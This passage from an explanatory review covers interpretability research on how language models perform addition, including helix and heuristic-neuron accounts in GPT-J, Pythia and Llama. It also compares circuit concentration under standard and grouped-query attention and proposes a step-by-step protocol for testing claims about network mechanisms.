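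To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, researchers gave the model a different problem, replaced its internal vector for the first number with the helix for the first number in the original problem, and measured how much the original answer's score rose. It rose by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's own vector for that number and 3.09 when they inserted a polynomial curve. Further interventions suggested that attention moves the two numbers to the last position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 then build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into an answer.

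This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses circular representations to add, but weaker evidence that it uses the Clock algorithm. Clock differs from Pizza in how it combines the two numbers, and Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that they could not isolate that step. They found a helix for each number and one for the sum, but only suppose that the model gets from the first two to the third by multiplying sines and cosines. The helix for the sum also had less causal effect in Llama than in the other two models. Kantamneni and Tegmark add that models of other sizes may use other algorithms.

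The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues would classify a neuron that responds to sums ending in 2 as a rule of thumb, but its response could equally be a wave with period 10 that peaks at 2. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the most important neurons in GPT-J followed waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. The papers still disagree about how the computation is organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe many independent neurons that each support a set of answers, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a group of layers that first builds a single representation of the sum.

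Neither paper shows that these models have an exact algorithm for addition. GPT-J got 80.5% of the sums right, Pythia 77.2% and Llama 98.0%. The errors don't determine which mechanism the models use, because a model can carry out a correct method imprecisely.

Later work supports a combined view. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that the neurons Llama uses for addition fall into groups with different wave periods, which makes it plausible that the two accounts describe many of the same neurons. Probes trained to find the waves in addition problems were also used to change the model's answers to questions about cyclic concepts, where counting starts over after the last item. This is evidence that the same representation serves several tasks within one model.

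How a model splits numbers into tokens may matter more than its size. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) describes models trained from scratch on addition. When a number took up several tokens, each token of the answer was a sum modulo 1,000, and circular representations emerged. When each number was a single token, the representation varied with the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark studied only models that used a single token for each number in the problems tested, so their findings may not apply to models that read one digit at a time.

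Evidence on model size is still limited. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) found similar trends in Llama models with about 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, but it measured whether neurons within each model keep their role when a problem appears in symbols, words or code. This doesn't show that the three models share a circuit. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) found that networks with 10 million to 100 million parameters, and a pretrained one with a billion, learned the digits of a sum in a similar order, which differs from the order people use. Networks of different sizes could show this behaviour through different mechanisms.

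Repeating a training run can show which parts of a result are stable and which are accidental. In *Assign and Add* (2026), a second run of a small network on a task combining assignment and modular addition showed the same sudden changes in accuracy as the first, but at different times. The first run's weakness on certain problems also reappeared in the second, but on problems written the other way round. From the first run alone, the experimenters might have concluded that the task determined which problems had this weakness.

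### Attention type and circuit concentration

A circuit that is easy to find in one model may be spread over many components in another. Venkatesh (2026) argues in *Architecture, Not Scale* that this depends more on the type of attention than on model size, although researchers often expect circuits to become more spread out as models grow.

In standard multi-head attention, each head has its own weights for comparing positions and for choosing what to copy from them. In grouped-query attention, several heads share some of these weights, the key and value weights, which saves memory. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 heads per layer but only four sets of key and value weights.

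Venkatesh compared three Pythia models, which use standard attention, with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. The tasks were tracking names, copying from a repeated sequence, and recalling facts that all three models in a family knew. In the name task, a model reads "Ann and Carl met, and Carl gave a book to" and should predict "Ann". The table shows how many attention heads Venkatesh had to remove, starting with the most important, to cause 80% of the possible damage.

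| Model | Attention | Names | Copying | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | Standard | 5 | could not do the task | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Standard | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | Standard | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Grouped-query | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The contrast is large, but six models from two families amount to a single comparison between attention types. The families also differ in training data, tokenisation and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges, and the fact questions had a different format for Qwen. Isolating the effect of attention would require training matched models that differ only in attention type. Some of the numbers are also unstable. Four removals were enough, instead of 93, when the test covered all the facts that Pythia-6.9B knew, and the paper gives both one and eight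 removals for the smallest Qwen model on facts.

The removals also may not identify heads that are specific to each task. In the two larger Qwen models, the most important head was in the first attention layer for both names and facts. The circuits for these tasks may be concentrated there, or the model may need this layer for almost everything. Removing random heads from middle layers did no harm, so not every removal matters, but this doesn't test whether the first-layer head is specific to the task. A better control would be to replace the head's output with values from other prompts, as Yavuz did, and to check whether removing the head also harms unrelated tasks.

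### A protocol for claims about mechanism

Suppose a researcher suspects that narrow networks learn a rule for addition on a 12-hour clock, while wide ones learn ordinary addition and store the exceptions. Studying one narrow and one wide network closely would not be enough to show this. A fuller test could go as follows.

1. Before training, write down the candidate solutions and the cases on which they disagree. Here these are pairs that wrap round and are missing from the training data. If two candidates always give the same answers, find an intervention that separates them. For Clock and Pizza, this could be to leave only one circle and test numbers that are nearly opposite each other on it.

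2. Vary width, training data and seed together. Five widths, three shares of wrapping pairs and ten seeds make 150 networks, which is affordable at this scale. Vary depth in a separate set of runs, choose a suitable learning rate for each size, and keep the runs that fail. If all ten seeds in one condition give the same mechanism, up to about a quarter of such networks could still use another one, at the usual 95% confidence level.

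3. Test each network at several points in training, including long after it has reached high accuracy. In Li and Webb's large network, the mechanism changed well after the network could solve new prompts.

4. Predict how each candidate's answers should change under an intervention, then carry it out with activations from other inputs as well as with zeros. Repeat it on random components, and on a network trained so that it has to use the rival solution. If the test can't identify the rival there, its failure to find the rival elsewhere means little.

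5. Remove the proposed circuit and see what the network can still do. Check rare and mislabelled training examples separately, because a second mechanism may handle only those.

6. Report how many networks used each solution at each width and with each dataset, including those that used a mixture or neither. Then predict the result for a width and a dataset outside the original set, and train those networks last.
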